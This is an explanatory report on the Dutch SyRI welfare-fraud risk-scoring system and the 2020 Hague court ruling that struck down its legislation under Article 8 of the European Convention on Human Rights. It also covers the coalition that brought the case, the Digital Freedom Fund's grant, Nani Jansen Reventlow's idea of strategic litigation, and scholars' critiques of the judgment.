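# Nani Jansen Reventlow, the Digital Freedom Fund and the court case against the Dutch SyRI welfare algorithm

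## What SyRI did, and who Jansen Reventlow and the Digital Freedom Fund are

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes, and possible breaches of labour law. Officials used it to link personal data from different public bodies and pick out people to investigate. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence.

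A coalition of Dutch civil society organisations brought the case, and the country's trade union federation joined them. The Digital Freedom Fund, a foundation that supports court cases on digital rights in Europe, reports in *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm* that it gave the coalition a grant. Its founder and director at the time, the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow, later cited the ruling as an example of how people can hold algorithms to account in court. Neither she nor the fund was a claimant or argued the case.

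### How the system worked

The government kept the core of SyRI secret, so the fullest public description is in The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The judges pieced that description together from the legislation and what the State told them.

Dutch agencies had been linking files for years before SyRI had a legal basis. In 2003 they agreed to form joint intervention teams against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. The Waterproof project, launched in 2005, compared water companies' consumption figures with the declared living situations of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. When the Dutch data protection authority criticised the linking, investigators moved the work into a separate environment they called the black box. An amendment to the SUWI Act, the law on how the state administers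 work and income, gave SyRI a legal basis from 1 January 2014, and a decree set out the detailed rules.

Under those rules, a SyRI project began when two or more public bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run the system for them. Municipalities could apply, as could the tax administration, the immigration service, the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, and the labour inspectorate. Applicants had to state their aim, how long the project was meant to last, the data each would supply and the risk model they wanted to use. Each body judged for itself whether handing over its data was necessary and proportionate. A steering group drawn largely from the same agencies advised the minister, who announced the start date in the Government Gazette.

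The decree listed 17 categories of data that a project could use. They included data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education funding, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and a person's record of complying with regulations. For health insurance, officials could use only whether a person was insured.

The participating bodies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that already handled data exchange for municipal benefit offices. The Bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key file showing which code belonged to whom. Each person had the same code in every file, so the Bureau could join their records without showing their name. It then ran the joined records through the risk model.

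In court the State explained that a risk model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. An indicator is a piece of information that makes some circumstance plausible. Examples in the legislative papers included a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, and a person who rents several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers a number of vehicles in a short time. Each indicator earned points, and an improbable indicator earned more than a common one. Records that scored below the cut-off dropped out, and the rest became potential hits.

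The real indicators and weights remain secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that very low water use earns 2 points, several newly registered vehicles earn 3, and savings that the benefits office does not know about earn 5. A household needs at least 6 points to become a potential hit. One with low water use and unknown savings scores 7 and is flagged. One with low water use and several new vehicles scores 5 and is not. If officials lowered the cut-off to 5, both households would be flagged.

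The problem with awarding points for rarity is that plenty of rare things are innocent. An indicator is informative to the extent that it is more common among people who commit fraud than among people who don't. If (to invent figures again) 4 in 100 fraudulent households and 2 in 100 honest ones use very little water, low water use is rare in both groups and only doubles the odds of fraud. The State gave low water use as an example of an indicator, since it may mean that a person who claims a single person's benefit is living with somebody elsewhere. But AlgorithmWatch pointed out in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) that it may also mean a frugal life, a rainwater tank or a broken meter. The State told the court that inspectors had validated the model and that the indicators had been proven in practice, but it did not show how.

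For each potential hit, the Bureau used the key file to restore the name or address and sent the data to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate. The Bureau had to destroy its remaining project files within four weeks. Staff at the inspectorate then went through the decrypted cases, removed those they considered false positives and decided which were worth investigating. Each case they selected became a risk report, which the minister passed to the bodies in the alliance. The police and the public prosecution service could not apply for a project or feed data into one, but they could ask for risk reports.

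A risk report marked a person or organisation as worth investigating. It did not establish fraud, and no agency could impose a penalty based on the report alone. The report went into a register for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned. People could ask whether the register held a report about them, but someone who had not been told might have no reason to ask. People whose data had gone through the system without producing a report would not hear of it either, unless they read the Gazette or their municipality chose to send a letter.

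The parties disagreed about how sophisticated SyRI was. The coalition said it involved deep learning and data mining, while the State described a simple decision tree that compared facts already on file. A points table and a threshold could do everything the State described. The Hague District Court could not check either account because the State would not disclose the model, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour to it. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the judges accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but they noted that the legislation left room for it.

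### Where the government used it

In June 2018 the city government of Rotterdam announced that officials would link the data of all households in two neighbourhoods, Bloemhof and Hillesluis, and on one adjoining street, to combat fraud involving social provisions and income-dependent schemes (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis*, 2018). If the system found an unexpected combination of data, a team from the cooperating agencies would investigate the household. The city did not list the categories of data or the indicators.

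According to The Correspondent (2020), a journalism website, officials in that project examined about 12,000 addresses, and the Bureau's algorithm marked 1,263 of them, roughly one in ten, as suspicious. The article attributes the selection to the Bureau, so the figure probably counts potential hits before the inspectorate removed false positives. It does not show how many of those households had committed fraud. The mayor stopped the project in July 2019.

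Bloemhof and Hillesluis were typical of the places where SyRI ran. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used the system only in what it called problem districts. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, describes these as neighbourhoods with high rates of poverty, crime, unemployment and welfare receipt. Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023) adds that nothing in the design confined SyRI to such areas. The choice came at least partly from policy, because the only risk model that the inspectorate had validated belonged to a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", meant to improve living conditions in run-down districts as well as to catch fraud. Since SyRI was never used in a prosperous suburb, it is unclear whether the Rotterdam rate of one in ten is high or whether the same model would have produced a similar rate there.

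Four municipalities started five projects from 2015 onwards, and most went badly. Wieringa traced their histories through official papers, many of which the coalition had obtained through a freedom of information request. Eindhoven started the first project in 2015. Rotterdam began one in another neighbourhood in 2016 but gave it up after a month for lack of capacity. Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam, started its project in April 2016. Haarlem began a project in 2018, Rotterdam began its second the same year, and both municipalities cancelled these projects in 2019.

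The other two projects, in Eindhoven and Capelle, reached the end. The Eindhoven team had so much trouble with data quality and with combining the data that it largely worked around SyRI for half of the investigation and did the other half entirely without it. The evaluators in Capelle concluded that the system had produced nothing they had not already found by other means, and nobody followed up any of its leads. In 2019 research cited by AlgorithmWatch, the newspaper de Volkskrant found that no SyRI project had detected a new case of fraud. On this record SyRI was a poor detection tool, yet it processed the data of everyone in the districts where it ran.

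### Jansen Reventlow and the fund

Jansen Reventlow worked on press freedom before she turned to algorithms. According to the CV she publishes, she trained in law in Amsterdam and at Columbia University in New York, then spent four years at a commercial law firm, where her work included advice on European privacy rules. In 2011 she joined the Media Legal Defence Initiative, a London organisation that defends journalists and bloggers, and in 2014 she became its legal director. There she represented clients or advised on cases in more than 50 national jurisdictions and before international courts. She obtained the first judgments on freedom of expression from both the East African Court of Justice and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

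In 2016 she moved to a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. There she created Catalysts for Collaboration, a set of case studies and best practices to encourage lawyers to work with people from other disciplines on digital rights cases. She directed the Digital Freedom Fund from March 2017 until December 2021. During those years she also taught at Columbia and helped the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner prepare a 2019 recommendation on artificial intelligence. In June 2021 she founded Systemic Justice, an organisation that works on litigation with communities fighting for racial, social and economic justice.

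In an early interview with Legal Dialogue, Jansen Reventlow traced the idea for the fund to a 2016 meeting in Berlin that the Open Society Foundation had organised for people working on digital rights. Participants wanted more effort to go into litigation, which led to a separate body to support it. The fund opened officially in October 2017, after a summer of interviews with litigators and campaigners about what they needed. Many asked for better coordination and more information sharing.

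The fund gives money to organisations and individuals who bring lawsuits, but does not sue anyone itself. It also puts them in touch with others who can strengthen their cases. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Grantee profile* of the fund also mentions technical support and training. The sums are modest for an organisation working across a continent. By late 2023, it had approved 100 grants and paid out a little over 4 million euros in around 30 countries, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2023*.

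The coalition's summons in the SyRI case is dated 27 March 2018. The Digital Freedom Fund began making grants in the middle of that year, according to its *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025), so it funded a case that others had already conceived and filed.

The fund looks for strategic litigation, a term Jansen Reventlow defined in a lecture on 30 January 2020, six days before the SyRI ruling. She was speaking at a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In *Making Accountability Real*, Jansen Reventlow (2020) gave three features of strategic litigation. The case aims to change the law, how officials apply it or wider policy. Its intended effect reaches beyond the people who bring it. It is also part of a larger strategy or movement that combines court work with advocacy, lobbying and campaigning, a feature she called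 crucial.

A man who sues to recover a benefit payment that an agency wrongly stopped has what he wanted once the money arrives. If he instead asks the court to set aside the agency's rule for everyone subject to it, while a union and a group of journalists make the same case in public, he might lose his own claim and still help to get the rule changed. Jansen Reventlow had made a similar point to Legal Dialogue when she explained how the fund would choose its cases. She said that a defeat that engages the public can push a legislature to act, while a good precedent may achieve little if nobody makes sure the authorities carry it out. She therefore wanted applicants to tell her who their partners were, who would handle the advocacy, and what they planned to do after the judgment.

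## Building and funding the case

### The decision to sue

In 2014 the members of the Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights, a Dutch network of privacy and civil rights groups, met monthly and often discussed SyRI. Parliament had already approved the system. Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) recall in *The SyRI Victory* that no politician voted against it, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both objected to the range of purposes and data it covered. Tijmen Wisman chaired the Platform, and Merel Hendrickx was a lawyer at the Public Interest Litigation Project, part of the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM). Their two organisations later led the case.

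No one in parliament voted against the law, so campaigners had no opposition there to build on. Few members seem to have thought hard about it. According to the human rights website OpenGlobalRights, several had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper later asked them.

Jelle Klaas, a human rights lawyer looking for strategic cases, first heard about SyRI at one of the Platform's meetings. According to The Correspondent, he thought a lawsuit made sense only if court was the best place to tackle the problem. He thought this was true of SyRI because the law had passed and the time for lobbying was over. A ruling could also set a precedent for other kinds of risk profiling.

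In an online question session, *Hi, I’m Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, the claimants' lawyer Anton Ekker recalled that the coalition had approached the social affairs ministry before suing. The officials they met did not seem to understand the privacy and human rights problems. So Klaas was probably right about national politics, but city governments also had a say, since they decided whether to apply for a SyRI project. Rotterdam's mayor later proved easier to persuade than the ministry.

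The coalition challenged the legislation as a whole because it did not want to win and then see SyRI return with a few small changes. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must apply treaty provisions that bind everyone, so the claimants built their case around Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Before the trial they also filed a freedom of information request for the algorithm and its indicators. Ekker said the State missed its legal deadlines and in the end gave them little relevant information. The papers helped explain the history of the five projects but did not reveal the risk model.

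The coalition then asked The Hague District Court to order the State to disclose the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle. The judges refused, partly because the claimants could seek disclosure through a separate administrative law procedure. So the coalition never saw the model it was suing over. It had prepared for this by listing the secrecy of the risk models among its complaints. Ekker thinks the shortage of technical detail probably helped the claimants, even though it made SyRI harder for the judges to understand.

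### Who could claim

Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue to defend the interests that its articles of association commit it to protect. NJCM, the Platform and a third group, Privacy First, easily met that test.

The State objected to the participation of the Koepel van DBC-Vrije Praktijken, an umbrella organisation for psychotherapists, psychiatrists and their patients. The group feared that SyRI might use medical data, and the State replied that the law did not permit this. The judges admitted the group anyway because other data that SyRI could use, such as records of a person's duty to return to work, might concern its patients.

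The Platform also wanted famous people to join the case. Maxim Februari, a writer and philosopher, had warned in a newspaper column in October 2014 that totalitarianism was spreading through the country without politicians noticing. The novelist Tommy Wieringa (not the researcher Maranke Wieringa) had attacked the government's fraud policy in a public lecture. Both agreed to become claimants.

They were good at explaining an abstract system. In January 2018 Tommy Wieringa appeared on a television talk show, where another guest asked what was wrong with SyRI if it helped to find a drugs laboratory. Wieringa responded by asking the man when he was last tested for a sexually transmitted disease, and what the result was. Hendrickx and Wisman say the talk show and the wider publicity campaign brought the case to the attention of FNV, the largest Dutch trade union.

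The court declared the two writers' claims inadmissible because neither had shown a concrete link between his own life and the data in SyRI. The judges did not consider it enough that the law could in principle apply to anyone. A resident of a neighbourhood where SyRI had run could probably have shown such a link, but no resident was among the claimants. The ruling did little harm to the coalition's case, since the organisations made the same arguments. The coalition lost only the writers' request to ban the State from processing their own data.

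The judges also ruled out the National Client Participation Council, a statutory body in which representatives of people who use the benefits agencies advise on policy. The State had not objected to the council, but the judges found that it had no legal personality and therefore could not sue. It was the only original claimant whose main job was to speak for people who depend on those agencies. The four remaining organisations worked on human rights, privacy and mental healthcare.

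### The summons, the union and Rotterdam

The coalition served its summons on 27 March 2018. It made nine claims, and told the judges at the hearing that its main aim was to end the binding effect of the SyRI legislation. In case the judges refused, it also challenged individual parts of the legislation, including the list of data categories and the rule that people learned of a risk report only if they asked. The coalition also wanted the State to destroy all the personal data it had collected for SyRI, but the court found that request too general to grant.

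Kitty Jong, deputy chair of FNV, heard about the case from a colleague after the coalition had served the summons. She was already worried about how the state treated people on benefits. Some had shown her the forms they had to fill in, which she could not understand despite her university degree. She reasoned that a strike would be of little use against social security rules and that a lawsuit was the better tool.

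FNV joined the coalition in July 2018, and the court admitted it to the proceedings on 26 September. It supported the other claimants without making claims of its own, but its arrival allowed the lawyers another round of written argument. They used this mainly to raise the GDPR and its rules on automated decisions, which had begun to apply on 25 May 2018, two months after the summons. The judges later decided the case without ruling on the specific GDPR articles that the coalition had cited.

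The union was more useful outside the courtroom. The privacy groups knew a great deal about SyRI but had no direct contact with the people it affected. FNV had active members and volunteers all over Rotterdam, though it knew little about digital rights. Hendrickx and Wisman describe how the two sides combined their knowledge in a campaign with flyers, posters and information leaflets in the neighbourhoods where the city was using SyRI.

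On 19 June 2019 about 80 residents, most of them of Moroccan descent, came to a meeting there. One asked whether the project was discriminatory. Wisman answered that selecting only certain neighbourhoods did discriminate, though by class and not necessarily by race. On 27 June a group of residents gave the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, a book about corruption in Dutch politics and business to argue that the serious fraud was elsewhere. On 2 July Aboutaleb told the city council that SyRI was "a Moloch of bureaucracy" and stopped the project.

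Hendrickx and Wisman call this the first battle won, and the timing supports them. But Aboutaleb's phrase suggests that he also found the system cumbersome, and Haarlem cancelled its project the same year, so practical problems may also have contributed. The decision ended the use of SyRI in those neighbourhoods seven months before the judges ruled. It did not change the law, and any other municipality could still apply to use the system.

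### What the fund paid for, and when

The Digital Freedom Fund's page about the case lists its grant as EUR 60,990 of "Single Instance Litigation Support", meaning support for one round of a case before one court. The grant therefore covered the proceedings in The Hague but would not have covered an appeal. The State did not appeal, so the coalition was not affected by this limit, which became a problem for other grantees.

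The grant was large by the standards of the Digital Freedom Fund, whose 21 single-instance grants between 2018 and 2020 averaged EUR 37,191. Wouter de Iongh, a consultant whose firm evaluated the fund's first three years, reports in *An Important New Node in the Digital Rights Network* (2020) that the fund limited what grantees could spend on legal fees, advocacy and running costs, and did not cover the other side's costs if grantees lost. Some applicants told the evaluators that the application took too much work for the money on offer.

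In the Digital Freedom Fund's *2020 Annual Report* (2021), its directors wrote that funding one round of litigation at a time had hampered their support for truly strategic cases. From 2021, the fund offered grants that could cover a case from the first court to the last.

The fund's case page gives no date for the SyRI grant, but it was probably not made in 2018. In *Charting DFF's First Chapters* (2020), Jansen Reventlow included the case among the 23 grants the fund had made by the end of 2019. The fund granted only EUR 67,595 in 2018, and its later review counts five grants signed that year. If SyRI had been one of them, EUR 6,605 would have been left for the other four. Even at EUR 2,889 each, the smallest grant the fund made up to the end of 2024, those four would have cost EUR 11,556.

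The grant therefore very probably dates from 2019. The fund's reports disagree on how many grants it made in 2018, and if it made fewer than five, the figures could just about fit a 2018 date.

The fund's money may well have helped a coalition of volunteers and small organisations to keep going until the hearing on 29 October 2019, but it cannot explain how they came to sue. The coalition had served its summons before the fund made any grants, and if the SyRI grant came in 2019, even FNV had joined before it. Ekker's recollection seems to point to an earlier date for the grant. Asked about the challenges of the case, he said that the privacy organisations had put a lot of effort into forming a coalition and that fortunately the fund had provided financial support, which can easily be read to mean that the money helped to bring them together.

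Hendrickx and Wisman call the fund's money and its network of professionals indispensable. They were writing on the fund's own website, where one would expect praise, but the costs award suggests they were right about the money. The Hague District Court ordered the State to pay the winning side EUR 3,250.51, made up of EUR 98.01 for the summons, EUR 1,252 in court fees and EUR 1,900.50 for lawyers, which the judges calculated from a points scale rather than actual bills. The total was about 5% of the grant, so a group that funds a case like this itself will not get its money back by winning.

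If the judges had ordered the coalition to pay the State's costs, the same scale would most likely have limited the bill to a few thousand euros as well. The grant does not reflect the full cost of the case, because much of the work was unpaid. Four members of the Platform went through the documents and emailed drafts to the lawyers, and Wisman worked late into the night while finishing his doctoral thesis.

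### How the UN came to file a brief

The fund also helped by holding meetings, which brought Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, into the SyRI case.

Accounts differ on how this happened. According to The Correspondent, it began in October 2018 at a retreat the fund held in Belgrade, where Klaas met Christiaan van Veen. Van Veen, who worked with Alston, gave a talk there about their research on "digital welfare states", meaning governments that run their benefits systems through databases and algorithms. He saw SyRI as another example, and he and Klaas discussed whether Alston could write to the court. Hendrickx and Wisman say that Alston learned of the case at the fund's strategy meeting in February 2019.

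Both accounts can be true if Van Veen learned of the case in Belgrade and Alston heard of it four months later. In both accounts, the connection came from a meeting, not from the grant. If the grant dates from 2019, the fund had introduced Klaas to Van Veen before it gave the coalition any money.

An amicus brief is unusual in the Netherlands, but no rule forbids it. Alston's dates from September 2019 according to The Correspondent, or October according to an OpenGlobalRights article by Van Veen, whose research project at New York University helped to prepare the brief. Van Veen describes the original lawsuit as "a relatively mainstream privacy action", led mostly by privacy groups and two prominent people worried about surveillance in general. FNV had begun to shift attention to the harsh treatment of people on benefits. Alston's brief went further, dealing with surveillance and discrimination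 in poor neighbourhoods, and with the right to social security as well as privacy.

Alston also compared SyRI with similar Dutch systems for detecting tax fraud among people on middle and higher incomes. Those systems had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared, while SyRI had lasted for years in neighbourhoods where people had less power to object. An argument based only on privacy would not have included this disparity.

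Ekker says the brief "certainly helped" to make the judges aware of what the case meant for society, but he could only guess at their thinking. In their judgment, the judges noted Alston's support for the argument that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. But the coalition had made no separate claim about discrimination or the right to social security, so his points could count only as part of the dispute over Article 8.

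The effect on publicity is easier to see. Alston talked about SyRI on Dutch national television, and his warning that societies were "stumbling zombielike into a digital welfare dystopia" was widely reported. Van Veen saw two peaks in media attention, one during the Rotterdam campaign and another after the brief came out.

### Was it strategic litigation?

The case had the aim that Jansen Reventlow's definition requires, since the coalition asked the judges to disable national legislation and sought no compensation. The ruling formally applies not only to the four admitted organisations but also to the people whose interests they represent. This group is wide, because Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands.

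The coalition also ran a wider campaign, but much of it took shape after the case had begun. When the coalition served its summons, it had two well-known writers and a publicity drive, but not yet the union, the contacts in Rotterdam or the support of the UN. The union joined because the publicity worked, and the UN's Philip Alston became involved because two people happened to attend the same retreat. An application that had to name every partner in advance would have left out the most effective ones.

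In *SyRI*, a master's thesis based on interviews with the coalition's members, Voeten concludes that the coalition won the lawsuit without changing how the government talked about such systems. Jansen Reventlow had wanted applicants to plan for the period after a judgment, but the SyRI grant paid for only one round of litigation. The fund did not make its first grant for work after a judgment until 2023.

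## What the court decided and what it left open

### Why a treaty could defeat the law

The coalition could not invoke the Dutch constitution against an act of parliament, so it relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken explain in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021) that such claims are common in the Netherlands. In the SyRI case, three district court judges used the treaty to set aside a law that nobody in parliament had voted against.

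Some politicians dislike this power. In a commentary on the ruling for a series of Dutch law reports, Dommering (2020) writes that members of the lower house increasingly complain that such cases are "too political" for judges, and replies that the house now has hardly any lawyers who know how treaties bind Dutch lawmakers.

Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is necessary in a democratic society. To meet the last condition, a state has to show a pressing social need and a fair balance between the purpose of the measure and the harm to private life. The State accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the parties argued about whether the interference was justified. The Hague District Court left the legislature some latitude but reviewed the law fully, not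 just for obvious errors (paragraph 6.43).

The court did not decide whether SyRI met the first condition, and critics later attacked this omission. The second condition caused no difficulty, because nobody disputed that fighting fraud serves the economic well-being of the country (6.74).

The parties disagreed about whether there was a pressing social need. The coalition argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results and that the government should instead demand more proof when people applied for benefits. The State put social security fraud at EUR 153 million and welfare fraud at between EUR 500 million and EUR 1 billion, and the coalition did not contest these figures. The judges thought that fraud on this scale justified action (6.76). They saw too little evidence that stricter checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary. They added that the case law of the European Court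 of Human Rights does not require a state to establish beforehand that a measure works (6.77).

This is the weakest part of the judgment. The totals show that fraud was expensive, but not that SyRI could find it. The judges also didn't have to predict how well it would work, because the first projects had already gone badly. A commentary published on OpenGlobalRights called the judges' acceptance of the State's claim somewhat disappointing, but noted that the Convention gives states a margin of appreciation, meaning some freedom to judge what their own society needs. That margin is probably the best defence of the judges. If they had ruled that the country did not need a system like SyRI, it would have been harder to answer the complaint that they were doing politics.

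### Why the law failed the fair balance test

The judges began with S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom, a 2008 case about British police records. The European Court of Human Rights held there that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Netherlands claimed no such role, but the judges applied the principle anyway, because people find it difficult to see how a system like SyRI affects their private lives (6.84–6.85). The law therefore had to contain enough safeguards against abuse and arbitrary use, and the judges found two main gaps in them.

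One problem was that nobody outside the government could check the risk model (6.86–6.95). The SyRI legislation did not set out which facts could justify flagging someone, what type of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. The State gave the court some examples of indicators but did not explain what evidence supported them. A person with a risk report could therefore hardly contest it. People without a report could not find out whether the government had processed their data on correct grounds, and the judges held that destroying the data within four weeks of the analysis did not solve this (6.90).

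The State pointed out that inspectorate staff checked the results for errors. The judges considered this insufficient because the public did not know how staff made the final selection, and the data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and afterwards (6.94). However, the judges did not say that the government must always publish its model. Under paragraph 6.95, a law may also meet the court's standard if it contains further safeguards that make up for the lack of insight into the model. The judges gave no examples, but one might be a rule requiring an independent body to inspect the model in confidence.

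The other gap was that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all its data (6.96–6.106). The judges accepted that the law defined its purposes clearly enough. But because SyRI could use 17 broad categories of data, they found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that it could not use. Each participating body also assessed only the files it supplied.

Suppose a municipality decides that a project needs its housing records, the tax administration decides the same about its income data, and a benefits agency about its payment records. Each decision may be reasonable, but nobody has asked whether the project justifies combining all three datasets for every household in a neighbourhood. The steering group that advised the minister could not make up for this, because its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching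 fraud. One of these was the labour inspectorate, which could also take part in a project and chose the final cases (6.101).

The State cited earlier rulings that had allowed agencies to link files to select people for inspection. The judges answered that those cases involved limited sets of data and objectively justified risk profiles (6.102). The State also argued that it did not need a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of privacy risks, for each project because it had already done one for the law as a whole. The judges noted that this assessment predated the GDPR and that the State had not explained why it could not assess each project separately, given that there had been only five (6.105).

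Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed this passage because experts on artificial intelligence had recommended similar assessments. The passage is less useful as a precedent than it sounds because, as Appelman and colleagues point out, the judges criticised the State's approach but did not find a violation on that ground.

### How secrecy worked against the State

The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but it withheld the risk model and gave the judges no other objective information to verify that description (6.49). The description could have helped the State's defence, since a simple comparison of files is easier to justify than a system that learns by itself.

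The State's fear that people would adapt to the indicators was reasonable for something like water use, which a household can raise by leaving a tap open. But it was a poor reason to withhold all evidence about the model's accuracy. The State could have told the court how often flagged households had committed fraud, and nobody could have used that figure to avoid detection.

The secrecy weakened the State's case in two ways, although the judges did not assume that the State was lying. It made the interference more serious, because people could not follow what happened to their data (6.60 and 6.65). It also prevented the State from showing that the interference was proportionate (6.95). The coalition therefore did not need to prove that the model was biased or inaccurate, which it could not have done without seeing the model.

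In Sweden, a claimant lost in court because they had no access to the algorithm at issue. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was among the children affected, describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. In spring 2020 the city of Gothenburg first used an algorithm to assign children to schools. It sent hundreds to schools across the river, some more than ten kilometres from home. The software measured distances in a straight line, although Swedish courts require cities that allocate places by distance to use the walking or cycling route.

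In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole process, because correcting one child's placement would not have helped the others. Kronblad argued that the city had fully automated the decisions, which municipalities were not allowed to do until July 2022, and submitted a statistical analysis of the placements. The city replied that officials had used the system only as a support tool, but it offered no evidence for this and never handed over the algorithm. The court still held that Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and that the analysis was not enough.

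The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case. While an appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court was pending, the city's own auditors reported in March 2021 that the school authority had ignored warnings about the straight-line distances. They also found that the official who formally made the decisions had not seen those that went against parents' wishes. Kronblad submitted the report, but the Supreme Administrative Court also refused to hear the case and gave no reasons. The FEPS book's account comes from the losing party, but the auditors' findings support its main facts.

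Both governments gave reassuring descriptions of their systems but offered no proof. The lack of proof counted against the government in The Hague, but against the claimant in Gothenburg. One reason is that the Dutch State had admitted interfering with private life and had to justify it, whereas Kronblad first had to prove what the city had done. The coalition could also challenge a law that anyone could read and show from its text that safeguards were missing, while Kronblad had only the results of a hidden program. Kronblad now proposes that in cases about algorithms the authority should carry the burden of proof, because it has access to the system.

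### What the judges refused or left undecided

The coalition won only one of its nine claims, and only in part. The judges declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the decree, which dealt with SyRI itself, had no binding effect, so agencies could no longer use SyRI under this law. They could still form alliances and exchange data to fight fraud under Section 64, which the judges did not consider a breach of Article 8 on its own (6.110).

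The court held that the State did not have to disclose its risk models merely because the legislation was unlawful (6.115). It also rejected the request to destroy all SyRI data, partly because that question depended too much on individual circumstances to be decided in a collective case (6.117). Residents of the neighbourhoods concerned therefore did not learn from the ruling how the model had scored them.

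The judges found a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The system might make connections that reflected bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigrant background, and nobody could check whether the government had dealt with that risk (6.93–6.94). The judges also held that using SyRI only in "problem districts" was not necessarily disproportionate.

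The court also left open whether SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle forbids decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The coalition argued that a risk report was such a decision because inspectorate staff only removed false positives. The State denied this and said that the exceptions in the GDPR would apply in any case. The judges agreed with the coalition that a risk report has a significant effect on the person, but did not decide whether it met the rest of the definition or whether the State could rely on an exception (6.59–6.60). The court therefore did not settle how much work an official must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

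The judges agreed with the State that the government should use new technical means against fraud (6.4), and held that risk profiling by supervisory bodies does not in itself violate Article 8 (6.102). Because they accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning, they did not have to decide whether a system that did could pass the test. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, conclude that the ruling offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general because it is limited to the circumstances of the case. They still consider it important because it confirms that governments must be transparent when they use personal data.

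The State did not appeal, so the ruling became final without review by a higher court. According to Dommering, the State was considering whether to give SyRI more safeguards. The State lost the SyRI legislation but avoided the risk that a higher court would confirm the ruling's reasoning. The coalition kept its victory, but other judges may give a district court's judgment less weight than one from an appeal court or the supreme court.

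### What legal scholars made of the reasoning

Much of the criticism concerns how the judges combined two bodies of law. They interpreted Article 8 using three principles from EU data protection law: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for) and data minimisation (using no more data than that purpose requires). The Convention, however, belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU. EU law requires the EU's own fundamental rights to offer at least as much protection as the matching Convention rights, but that does not mean the Convention must offer everything that EU law adds.

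Dommering calls the judges' reasoning circular and thinks they should have declared a breach of EU law as well. Appelman and colleagues would also have preferred them to apply the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. They suggest that the judges chose Article 8 because it was more flexible and spared them a technical analysis of the GDPR, which might have required referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

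The judges can answer that the European Court of Human Rights already treats data protection as fundamental to private life (6.25). They also read the State's defence as implying that the law had to respect these principles (6.40). Dommering's approach would have led to the same result on a firmer legal basis, so the criticism matters mainly to courts elsewhere that are deciding whether to follow the judgment.

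The court's decision not to examine the first condition of Article 8 may have had worse consequences. That condition, "in accordance with the law", requires a law to be clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. The judges saw no need to examine it because the SyRI legislation failed on other grounds, and the European Court of Human Rights had taken the same approach in S. and Marper. Appelman and colleagues doubt that an approach from surveillance cases suits welfare fraud. They also object that it gives secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that better safeguards can repair. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, argue that digital welfare systems are likely to fall short of basic requirements of legality.

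A court needs only one ground to find a violation, so the omission did not affect the outcome. But it left unanswered a question that was awkward for the State, which had kept the indicators secret precisely so that people could not adjust their conduct to them. The State could have argued that the benefit rules already tell people what they may do, and that nobody has a right to know how investigators look for people who break them. A ruling on that argument would have been useful to anyone challenging a secret risk model.

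Appelman and colleagues also criticise the judges for discussing discrimination as part of transparency under Article 8, although Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination directly. This could lead governments to treat stigma and class bias as technical faults. In the judges' defence, the coalition had not included Article 14 in its claims, and nobody could have proved bias in a model that only the government had seen. The criticism still matters for future cases, because a government could publish unbiased indicators and keep searching only poor neighbourhoods.

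Dommering finds it remarkable that a case about the privacy of individuals included none of the people SyRI had harmed. This is largely because the system was secret, and people can hardly sue over a risk report they do not know about. Dommering notes that organisations acting for large groups now tend to bring such questions to European courts, as Big Brother Watch and others did when they challenged British mass surveillance.

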